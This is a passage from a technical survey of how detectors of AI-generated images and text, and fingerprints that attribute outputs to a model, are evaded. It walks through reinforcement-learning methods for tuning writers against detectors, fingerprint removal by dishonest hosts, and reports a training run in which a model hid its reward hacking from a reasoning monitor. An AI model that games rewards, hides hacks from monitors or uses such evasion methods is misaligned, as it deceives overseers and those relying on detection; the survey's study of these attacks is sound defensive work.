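A discriminator with limited capacity fails differently, because a generator can pass its test without coming close to the real distribution. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) calculates how few different samples the generator needs. Suppose the discriminator has n parameters, and ε is the smallest difference in its average scores that counts as telling two distributions apart. The generator then needs only about n/ε² different samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic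 factors, to pass for the entire real distribution. With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million images, which could be a small fraction of the real variety because the number of distinct kinds of real image may grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

The proof relies on the fact that a discriminator with n parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different scoring rules. Given enough real samples, each rule gives nearly the same average score on those samples as on the whole real distribution. A generator that simply memorized the samples and repeated them at random would therefore fool the discriminator. Giving the discriminator more examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

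The result covers only discriminators that judge one sample at a time. A detector that compares samples with each other could look for repeats. If a generator picks at random from 100 million images, a collection of about 12,000 of its outputs has an even chance of containing the same image twice. Arora and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that confirmed the lack of variety in practice. But a defender needs many outputs from the same source to use this method, so it doesn't help against someone who uses a GAN to make a single fake photograph.

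Arora and colleagues also explain why generators so often seem to win. They prove that a mixture of generators, whose number grows roughly in proportion to n, can keep any discriminator with n parameters within ε of guessing. This outcome is stable because neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. Again, the theorem shows only that the outcome exists, and they say that a simple training algorithm may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes more generally that a small measured distance between generated and real data may mean either that the two distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

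### New detectors and old generators

A defender needs to know whether images that got past one discriminator also get past a detector that had no part in training the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments with frozen generators suggest that this kind of evasion can transfer poorly, but their new discriminators were trained on output from the same generator they had to recognize. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested the harder case, in which a detector must recognize images from generators it was not trained on.

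Wang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on 11 generators, ten of which were not used in training. All 11 use convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up an image by repeatedly enlarging and filtering a smaller one. For one version of the classifier, they randomly blurred or compressed some of the training images, each with a probability of 10%. The table gives average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks fake images above real ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

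| Generator | What it produces | Unaltered training images | Some blurred or compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | New images | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | New images | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| BigGAN | New images | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| CycleGAN | Altered versions of an image | 84.0 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | Altered faces | 100 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | Images from another image | 67.0 | 89.5 |
| CRN | Scenes, without adversarial training | 93.5 | 98.2 |
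| IMLE | Scenes, without adversarial training | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| SITD | Brightened photos taken in the dark | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| SAN | Sharpened low-resolution images | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepFake | Swapped faces | 98.2 | 89.0 |
| Average | | 90.1 | 92.6 |

Other researchers released StyleGAN2, a redesigned successor to StyleGAN, after Wang and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper. The same classifier scored 99.1 on StyleGAN2's images without retraining. A generator can therefore fool its own discriminator throughout training and still be easy for a separate classifier to detect, even if that classifier was trained to detect only a different generator.

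Wang and colleagues attribute this to flaws that CNN generators share. The classifier also detected images from CRN and IMLE, which were trained without a discriminator, so the traces probably come partly from how these networks build images. Analysis of fine detail showed repeating patterns of dots or lines in images from most of the generators. ProGAN's images had relatively few of these patterns, but the classifier still recognized the images perfectly after blurring or compression, so it must use other cues as well. Average precision across all the generators also rose with the variety of the training images, from 81.3 with ProGAN images of two kinds of subject to 91.4 with 16 kinds.

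These scores may overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Wang and colleagues computed average precision separately for each generator, and average precision does not depend on a threshold. An operator who doesn't know where a suspicious image came from has to choose a single threshold for all generators, and there may not be one that works, even if the detector ranks images well within each set. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020) reports tests on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concludes that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

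The "for now" in Wang and colleagues' title refers partly to the theory. They write that no GAN of the time had trained until the generator won, and that if one did, its images might suddenly become indistinguishable from real ones. Arora and colleagues write that the generator usually does win in practice. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if they concern different discriminators. A generator may keep the discriminator it trains with close to guessing, while a new discriminator trained for longer on the generator's frozen output still tells its images from real ones.

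Wang and colleagues also point out that a forger usually needs just one image and can choose whichever one passes. A detector that catches 95% of a generator's output still misses one image in 20. To choose well, the forger needs some feedback from the detector or a good surrogate, but no training. The classifier also did no better than chance on faces reshaped with ordinary photo-editing software, an older method of forgery.

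These results are consistent with the weak claim that a static detector fails against an adversary with feedback, because no generator in the test had trained against Wang and colleagues' classifier. But the argument for the strong claim assumes that an adversary who beats one detector must have come close to matching legitimate behavior, and the results are evidence against that assumption.

### Generators of 2025 and 2026

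Most current image generators are not GANs. *GenSyn10* (2026) describes two from late 2025, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, that use a large model to interpret the user's request and another model to produce the image. It notes that each family of generators leaves its own kind of artifact, which creates problems for existing detectors. Wang and colleagues expected their approach to keep working on future generators only if they used similar building blocks.

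High scores are still common in 2026, but they often come from tests on images made by older generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.93% on a benchmark whose generators include ProGAN, StyleGAN, the first Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, all released by 2022. *AIGI-26* (2026) warns that a benchmark score reflects the generators that existed when the benchmark was built, however many it covers.

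*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) retrained four existing detectors on the same data as its own new detector, FOX, and tested all five on 33 generators. Fourteen of the generators came out after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v7 and Veo 3, and 12 came out in June 2024 or earlier. The paper gives averages for all 33 generators and for the newer ones, and the averages for the 12 oldest in the table can be calculated from those by subtraction.

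| Detector | AUROC, 12 oldest generators (approximate) | AUROC, 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.984 | 0.934 |
| B-Free | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.976 | 0.856 |
| RINE | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| SPAI | 0.813 | 0.825 |

The three detectors that did best on old generators all did worse on new ones, with DINO-MAC losing the most, while the two weakest detectors barely changed. Part of the decline may be an artifact of the test, because the researchers chose the final version of each detector by its performance on Chameleon, a 2024 collection of generated images that may include images from some of the older generators. Every detector still did far better than guessing on the newest generators, so those generators do leave traces.

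A detector with an AUROC of 0.934 can still miss most generated images when false positives must be rare. If the scores of real and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 42% of generated images at a false-positive rate of 1%, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.825 would catch about 16%. A platform on which most images are real would probably need a false-positive rate well below 1%, at which either detector would catch even fewer.

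Some kinds of image are harder to detect than these averages suggest. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) cites tests in which existing detectors did clearly worse on images with a lot of text. It also describes AI-GenBench, which presents generators to detectors in order of release, as an operator would encounter them. Retraining helps, since Wang and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to recognize images from a generator whose output is available for training, but the operator can retrain only after the new generator has appeared and somebody has collected its images.

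The decline in the table is closer to drift than to adaptation, because the test used generators as released, without tuning any of them against the five detectors. A later section covers deliberate removal of the traces, which is a harder test.

### A detection signal that entered training by accident

Developers can also include a detector in training by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. Reward hacks earn a high grade without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell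 by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

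## Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Schools, publishers and content moderators use them, and a false positive can mean accusing an honest writer. The behavioral fingerprint is the writing itself, which anyone who runs a language model can change. Unlike a GAN's generator, a language model doesn't come with a detector to train against, but its user can often get scores from a public detector or build a surrogate detector.

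### Two kinds of detector

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. It can also calculate how probable each token in a finished text was. Statistical detectors turn these probabilities into a score. The simplest score is perplexity, which is 20 if the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 20. Language models tend to choose likely tokens, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

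Perplexity depends on the subject as well as the author, since legal boilerplate is predictable whoever writes it. Fast-DetectGPT therefore compares the probability of the actual tokens with that of tokens a model would have generated in the same places. Binoculars uses two models and divides the text's perplexity under one of them by a measure of how improbable the other's predictions are under that same model. Both methods need labeled examples only to set a threshold.

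Trained classifiers learn to distinguish AI-written from human text using labeled examples of both. A simple one counts short sequences of words. Most others fine-tune a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa to output the probability that a text is AI-written. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the newer MAGE on output from 27 models. RADAR alternates between training its detector and training a paraphrasing model to fool it, so the two co-evolve.

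Neither kind needs help from the model's developer, unlike watermarks, and neither tries to name the model behind a text. Later sections cover both.

### Training a writer on a detector's score

An adversary can train a language model against a detector without access to the detector's internals. The model writes several versions of a text, the detector scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better versions more likely. Suppose the detector puts the probability of AI authorship at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for four versions. The reward is one minus this probability, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.122. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations from the average, here −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. It then makes the tokens of the fourth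 version more probable and those of the first two less probable. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag all four versions, so an adversary who saw only its decisions would have to reward them equally and would learn nothing from this round.

Training on this reward alone can produce gibberish that scores well, so researchers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the tuned model's output and the original model's.

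In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (2024), Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a language model can be tuned to evade detectors. According to the 2023 workshop version of their paper, less than a day of tuning a Llama 2 model lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector from 0.84 to 0.62. The model's perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how much the tuning damaged it, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. When they let perplexity rise to 9.9, AUROC fell to 0.30. The tuning also helped the model evade detectors it had not been tuned against, and they advised against continuing to rely on detectors of AI-written text.

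More recent work shows that a near-perfect result against one detector can mean much less against others. In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) built a system called SHADE for a contest whose detectors they could not query. They made a surrogate that copied the design of a leading detector from the year before but used a smaller language model at its core. The surrogate had an F1 score of 99% on that year's validation data (F1 combines precision and catch rate). They then used GRPO to tune the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 against the surrogate.

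The surrogate accepted one of the model's 66 test texts as human (1.5%) before the model was tuned, and 65 (98.5%) afterward. Some of this success came from selection, because SHADE writes up to ten versions of each text and uses the surrogate to choose one. With a single attempt per text, the surrogate accepted 39 of the tuned model's 66 texts (59.1%).

The evasion required a large change in how the model wrote. When Tommasel and Rodriguez doubled the KL penalty, the evasion success rate fell from 98.5% to 80.3%. When they removed the penalty, the model repeated the same tokens. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much a model can change. The success rate was then 80.3% with no penalty but only 9.1% with the penalty setting that had worked best before.

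As a side effect, the text became simpler and less varied. Average length fell from 551 words to 374, and a standard readability score, on which higher means easier to read, rose from 41.9 to 52.7. The share of repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. The ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.478 to 0.414, although shorter texts normally score higher on this measure. None of these changes makes the text more human, and Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model may have learned patterns that exploit the surrogate in particular. SHADE's two entries came only sixth and seventh against the contest's unseen detectors.

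A developer can also tune a model to make its output easier to detect. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) describes training on pairs of responses, chosen by combining a detector's score for how machine-written they are with a score for how well they do the task. This helps only with developers who want people to recognize their models' output.

### Evasion of detectors outside the training

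Two other systems from 2026 did better against held-out detectors. Both paraphrase text written by a language model. For *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to lower the scores that RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT assign, with a much smaller reward for preserving meaning. They held out Binoculars and MAGE. For each detector, they set the threshold at which it flagged 1% of 15,310 human texts, then measured the share of 14,656 AI-written texts it flagged.

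| Detector | Role | Catch rate, original AI text | Catch rate, ordinary paraphrase | Catch rate, StealthRL | AUROC, StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Training | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.691 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Training | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.089 |
| Binoculars | Held out | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.055 |
| MAGE | Held out | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.891 |

Three of the detectors were already weak on unaltered text at this threshold. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two versions of GPT-2, which may explain some of its weakness. The evasion transferred almost completely to Binoculars, perhaps because it and Fast-DetectGPT both use token probabilities. MAGE kept a high AUROC, but its catch rate still fell by nine tenths.

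After StealthRL's attack, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055, which means that it rated the human text as more machine-like in 94.5% of pairs of human and paraphrased text. Ranganath and Ramesh describe Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as close to random chance after the attack, but reversing Binoculars' scores would give an excellent detector of StealthRL's output. The paraphrases had apparently become harder to predict than human writing, with a perplexity under GPT-2 of 149, compared with 27 for the original AI text. An adversary could respond by aiming for the middle of the human range, but StealthRL's training did not reward this.

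StealthRL also made the text worse. An AI judge rated the quality of its paraphrases at 2.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for ordinary ones. On an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, its paraphrases averaged 0.316, compared with 0.967 for ordinary ones.

In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a system, DEPO, to maximize evasion while keeping average similarity to the original at or above 0.85. DEPO measures similarity with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts in context. During training, the weight on similarity rises when the average is below 0.85 and falls when it is above. They trained DEPO against MAGE alone, then tested both DEPO and StealthRL on five detectors. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each detector classified as human-written.

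| Detector | Original AI text | Ordinary paraphrase | DEPO | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (DEPO's training detector) | 1% | 3% | 73% | 2% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% | 99% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% | 100% |

DEPO transferred to held-out detectors, but much of its success against them came from paraphrasing itself. Compared with an ordinary paraphrase, training against MAGE raised the success rate by 70 percentage points on MAGE and by 10 to 18 points on the other detectors. Wang and colleagues also trained a version against RADAR, using a different collection of texts. That version got 95% of these texts past RADAR but only 19% past MAGE. The version trained against MAGE got 65% of them past RADAR and 86% past MAGE.

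RADAR caught 99% of StealthRL's paraphrases but only 72% of the originals. Learning to evade some detectors can therefore make text easier for another to catch. StealthRL's success against MAGE depends on the threshold. It appears to fail at the standard threshold of 0.5, which the table uses, but at a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, 79% of its paraphrases evaded detection.

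DEPO's ability to evade detection depended heavily on its similarity limit. With a limit of 0.85, MAGE gave the paraphrases an average AI probability of about 0.29. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 0.90, the average rose to 0.98 and almost no evasion remained. Ordinary paraphrases have an average similarity of 0.854, so a limit of 0.90 rules out changes in wording that leave the meaning intact. Evasion would therefore be much harder for a writer who has to keep the wording, for example in a quotation or contract, than for one who only has to keep the meaning.

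### Contests between builders and breakers

Researchers who attack a detector usually choose which one to attack, and researchers who build one choose the tests. PAN, a workshop series on the analysis of writing style, and ELOQUENT, a lab for evaluating language models, separate these roles in a joint contest called Voight-Kampff. PAN teams build detectors and submit them as finished software. ELOQUENT teams get summaries of human texts and try to produce AI-written versions that the detectors will accept as human. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) calls this a builder-breaker format. The contest measures how well evasion methods transfer to detectors that the breakers cannot query.

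*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24 detectors that had to judge one text at a time. In the 2024 task, detectors had to pick the human text out of a pair, which proved easy. The best 2025 detector, mdok, which was the model for SHADE's surrogate, averaged 0.989 across five measures of accuracy, with a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a miss rate of 1.8%. The runner-up scored 0.929, hardly better than the 0.922 of a simple word-counting baseline. Thirteen of the 21 teams that described their methods used a language model's internal representation of the text, and only three used perplexity.

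The breakers also improved in 2025. Five teams submitted ten sets of texts, and the most successful, which used a translation-based disguise, led to an average error of 0.626 across the detectors. Performance varied widely between detectors. Most scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on the breakers' texts, while mdok did well on these too. Its developers had trained it partly on disguised text and chosen the final version by its performance on 2,000 examples from other collections. Its one clear weakness was text from a paraphrasing program, of which it missed 42%, though Bevendorff and colleagues warn that this text was often of very poor quality.

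The detectors wrongly flagged about 15% of the human originals. All of these errors occurred on two texts, an introduction to language models and an extract from the Maastricht Treaty.

The 2026 contest used a different score for breakers, on which lower is better, so the results can't show whether breakers have become more successful since 2025. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that their team from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) took the first five places, although their table labels only four of those entries as theirs. The best entry scored 0.144, and SHADE's two scored 0.320 and 0.338. The UTS team used prompts to change how existing models wrote and picked the most promising results, whereas Tommasel and Rodriguez had tuned their models against a detector.

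### Why unfamiliar text gets through

Galat and Rizoiu studied which disguises still work after a detector's owner retrains it. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the 2025 contest data had an AUROC of 0.9994 on similar texts, but it accepted as human-written 99% of the texts that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote using the winning disguise of 2025. They then trained a larger classifier on AI-written text that included such disguises, and it accepted only 2.5%. Even a version trained on related disguises but not on this one accepted only 1.5%.

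This is strong evidence for retraining, but retraining may also have made the classifier worse at detecting Claude's undisguised writing. Disguised Claude texts fooled the retrained classifier 71 percentage points less often than undisguised ones did. Taken at face value, this means the classifier accepted about 74% of Claude's ordinary writing as human, a poor result for any detector.

One kind of disguise still worked after the retraining. Galat and Rizoiu had Claude write in the style of early twentieth-century English prose, and in the most successful variant 79.8% of the texts evaded the classifier. They then added about 1,000 passages of real prose from that period or earlier to the classifier's human examples. They predicted that this would lower the share to at most 20%, but it rose to 84.6%.

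They attribute the failure to gaps in the classifier's training data. Training fixes the boundary between human and AI text only where there are examples on both sides. Elsewhere the classifier extrapolates and can be confidently wrong. Text unlike the training data may therefore pass as human, while text that resembles the human training examples falls where the classifier is most accurate. To test this last claim, they asked Claude to imitate human passages from the contest's training data. The retrained classifiers accepted at most 0.6% of the imitations as human.

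The makeup of the contest data suggests a narrower explanation for the period prose. Of the 9,101 human training texts in the 2025 contest, 7,300 come from nineteenth-century fiction. Galat and Rizoiu took human examples for their retrained classifiers from this collection but generated their own AI examples, which included no period prose. If the human examples resembled the whole collection, the classifier could reduce its errors by treating old-fashioned prose as human. Adding more old prose to the human examples would strengthen this tendency.

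Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained three classifiers on the full contest data, which also contains 7,397 AI-written imitations of nineteenth-century fiction. These classifiers accepted only 19% of the same period-style texts. The retrained classifier seems to have lacked examples of AI-written period prose, which retraining could supply.

Other styles had the reverse result, with up to 93% of texts getting past the three classifiers trained on contest data but less than 10% getting past the retrained one. Only one approach, an unusual narrative form, worked against both the original three and the retrained classifier. At least 97% of its texts got past each of the three, and 65% got past the retrained one. All these figures come from texts that one language model wrote on 20 topics.

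The contest results suggest the same. The third-placed entry's name matches the 2025 disguise, and the ninth-placed entry's name matches the period-prose method, which is roughly the order to expect if most of the contest's detectors had trained only on contest data. A breaker who doesn't know what a detector trained on has to guess which disguise will work, and a wrong guess can make the text easier to detect.

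Imitating human writing works much better when it changes the model itself and not just the prompt. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, tuned Llama 3.1 on about 7,400 pairs of news articles, with the human article always marked as better than the model's own. They used no detector in this training. At a false-positive rate of 5%, MAGE's catch rate nevertheless fell from 99.7% to 5.7%. RADAR held up best, with a fall from 93.2% to 62.0% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which Pedrotti and colleagues suggest may be due to its adversarial training. (On abstracts of scientific papers, however, RADAR was of little use even before the tuning.)

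The tuned model's writing still differed from human writing. Pedrotti and colleagues measured how well a set of linguistic features separated human from AI-written articles, with higher scores meaning greater separation. The score was 0.7628 before tuning and 0.7635 after. Tuning had removed the cues the detectors relied on, but a new detector could have used others.

In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) tuned a small GPT-2 model on the human-written texts that a detector used as its reference. A new classifier could not learn to recognize the tuned model's output, even with every example correctly labeled. Retraining the detector would be useless against such an opponent. But their classifier had only 110 million parameters, so a larger one might have succeeded.

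### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that a good enough language model would defeat detectors of any size. Their proof uses the total variation distance, TV, between human and AI-written text. At a false-positive rate of a, the catch rate is at most a + TV, and never more than 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve that shows the catch rate for every value of a. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, where a = 1 − TV. It therefore misses the full area of 1 by a triangle whose base and height are both 1 − TV, which gives

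AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI-written and human-written text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595 or catch more than 11% of AI-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, until even the best detector does little better than guessing. They also showed that paraphrasing could defeat a range of existing detectors, including some that look for watermarks.

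The inequality is correct, but it has consequences only if TV is actually small. Solving it for TV shows how far apart two kinds of text must be for a detector to reach a given AUROC:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)).

The winning detector of 2025 had an average AUROC of 0.995, which implies a distance of at least about 0.9 between the human and AI-written texts in the contest. By the same calculation, StealthRL's paraphrases were at least 0.67 from human writing, since Binoculars with its scores reversed has an AUROC of 0.945 on them. The paraphrases got past all four detectors at a strict threshold but were still very different from human writing.

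A better language model also doesn't necessarily write more like a human. Developers train assistants to be helpful, clear and polite as well as to predict human text, and this can give their output a recognizable style. The argument applies best to an adversary who tunes a model specifically to match human writing, as Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues did on a small scale.

### Many samples from one source

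Total variation distance (TV) also depends on how much text the detector sees. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector with enough independent samples can succeed unless human and AI text have identical distributions, because the TV between collections of human and AI samples approaches 1 as the collections grow.

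Suppose a detector's scores for human texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its scores for AI-written texts follow the same curve shifted up by δ = 0.1. The total variation distance between the two curves is 0.04, so the detector is almost useless on a single text. If it averages the scores of n independent texts from the same source, the shift is still 0.1, but the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√n. An AI source's average minus a human source's average then has mean δ and standard deviation √(2/n). AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(δ√(n/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

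| Independent texts from one source | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 400 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 80% |

AUROC depends only on δ√n, where δ is the shift and n is the number of texts. A writer who publishes more must therefore shrink δ in proportion to 1/√n to stay equally well hidden. Keeping AUROC at 0.53 requires a shift of 0.01 over 100 texts and about 0.003 over 1,000. Tuning that gets single texts past a detector may be far from enough for a content farm that publishes thousands of them.

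Averaging a detector's scores over many texts works only if the scores shift in the direction the defender expects. StealthRL pushed the scores of two detectors well past the human range. A defender who averaged those scores would become more and more certain that a person had written the texts. To avoid this, the defender needs either labeled examples of the adversary's current output or a test that detects shifts in both directions.

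The defender also has to know which texts come from the same source, and an adversary can make this harder by spreading them over many accounts. Mixing in human writing helps the adversary too. If only half the texts are AI-written, the average shift is half as large, and the defender needs four times as many texts for the same AUROC.

Texts are not independent if they are copies or light edits of one another, because a copy adds no information. Sentences from a single essay are a poor substitute for separate texts, since they share a subject and a style. A writer's habits also affect all of their texts. Someone who writes simple, predictable prose will score a little high on every text, and averaging the scores does not remove this bias.

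Even a very small correlation of this kind greatly reduces the benefit of averaging many texts. If the scores of any two texts by the same writer have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average is (1 + 0.01(n − 1))/n instead of 1/n. A thousand texts then provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and AUROC is 0.75 instead of 0.99. AUROC never rises above 0.76, however many texts the defender collects from that writer. The defender can avoid this limit by comparing the writer's new texts with older ones, which cancels out personal habits, but only if the defender knows that the older texts are the writer's own work.

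## Identifying which AI model produced an output

Attribution means identifying which model produced an output. It is harder than detecting AI-written text, which treats all language models as one class. A developer may want to prove that somebody copied its model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) cites Llama3-V, whose makers released it in 2024 without crediting the model they had built it from, then withdrew it after outsiders used its responses to show the connection. A customer may want to check that a service runs the model it advertises, since a reseller can substitute a smaller model and keep charging the full rate, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out. Investigators may want to trace a harmful image to the generator that made it.

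These uses face different adversaries. Someone who copied a model wants to remove its fingerprint, and succeeds whenever the model isn't correctly identified. A dishonest reseller has to forge a fingerprint, because its cheap model must pass for a particular expensive one. Someone who spreads harmful images might do either.

### Natural and planted fingerprints

Some fingerprints arise unintentionally and can be found without changing the model. Models differ in wording and style, and a classifier can learn the differences from labeled outputs, although it can only choose among the models in its training data. An owner can also search automatically for a strange prompt that gets a particular answer only from its own model.

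An owner plants a fingerprint by training the model, before release, to give set answers to secret questions. In a scheme called EditMF, for example, the owner teaches the model about invented authors, novels and protagonists. A suspect model that can name the hero of a novel that doesn't exist is probably a copy. Another design plants a statistical preference for certain word sequences in answers on one subject, such as health. (This is a form of watermark.)

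### Ten schemes against a dishonest host

Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes, most of them planted. Their adversary has a full copy of the model and offers it to the public as a service. The adversary knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions, and has no other model of equal quality to answer with. The owner can only send questions to the service and read the answers. The researchers measured the share of the owner's questions that failed to produce a match, and the model's utility, which is its average score on four benchmarks relative to its score without the attack.

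The best attack made 94% to 100% of the questions fail for nine of the ten schemes, and 65% for the tenth, the statistical one. The table shows results from individual experiments. For the first four schemes, the owner accepted the secret answer anywhere in the response.

| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Questions that failed | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A set reply to a request to decrypt a message | 100% | Under 5% |
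| Chain & Hash | A random word in reply to an unusual question | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | An unlikely but sensible word | 100% | Under 5% |
| EditMF | Facts about invented novels | About 95% (Qwen model), 70% (Llama model) | Almost none |
| RoFL (natural) | A set reply to a string of odd characters | 100% | None |
| Domain-specific watermark | Preferred word sequences in health answers | 65% | About 8% |

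The schemes share weaknesses. A model gives a memorized secret answer with unusual confidence, so the host can detect those answers and alter only them. If the owner trains the answer in less firmly, ordinary fine-tuning erases it. Prompts found by automatic search look like gibberish, so a host can refuse them without affecting real customers. The statistical preference, meant for one subject, also appeared in about 35% of texts on unrelated prompts, which gave the adversary examples to learn it from.

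However, these rates are per question, and the owner can combine many questions to identify a model. The Chain & Hash experiment used 128 planted answers, so a failure rate of 95% leaves about six correct ones, and an unrelated model would be unlikely to produce six randomly chosen words. The watermark does better. Its owner counts a response as a match if so strong a preference would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Suppose the owner asks 20 questions and calls the model a copy if at least three responses match. Assuming the questions are independent, this test identifies a copy under attack 98.8% of the time and wrongly flags an unrelated model 0.1% of the time. Nasery and colleagues also mention repeated questions, but warn that the host could work out the subject and block it.

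Some newer schemes are designed to rely on accumulated evidence. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's identity over many natural-looking questions and can reconstruct it even when some answers fail. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) looks for planted structures of meaning in answers to ordinary questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its statistical fingerprint survived every attack in its tests, including fine-tuning and paraphrasing. The evidence for these schemes comes from their designers' own tests, and tests of that kind proved unreliable for image detectors.

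Keeping the test prompts secret seems to help. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), an adversary who knew the whole method trained a model to evade a surrogate set of prompts. The model's similarity to the original fell towards −1 on those prompts, but only to a limited extent on the owner's private ones. For one of the two models tested, stronger evasion training reduced similarity little further and badly damaged performance. This doesn't contradict the weak claim, because the adversary got no feedback from the private prompts.

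### Services that sell one model and run another

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) sorts dishonest providers by effort. Those making the least effort just swap the model. Others recognize published audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Those making the most effort try to imitate the genuine model's answers.

*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested imitation by training small models to pass for larger ones. The provider in the test knew the kind of questions the auditor would ask and how the auditor would judge the answers, but not the exact questions. The table shows how often three audits accepted a model as the 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 1.1.

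| Audit | 2-billion version | 2-billion version after training | Genuine 7-billion version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions designed to reveal identity | 12.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Classifier of writing style | 7.2% | 58.5% | 98.8% |
| Statistical comparison with genuine answers | 6.7% | 23.3% | 100% |

The statistical comparison was the hardest to fool here, but with two other pairs of models it accepted even the untrained small model in 33% and 43% of tests.

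Training gave the disguised model the larger model's style but not its ability. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the disguised model got 8.7% right and the genuine one got 49.6%. An auditor could detect the disguised model with a few dozen math problems, unless the provider recognized them and sent them to the genuine model. To match the genuine model's ability, the provider would need a model about as capable as the one it claims to sell, and would save little money. The weak claim excludes cases like this, where full imitation defeats the adversary's purpose.

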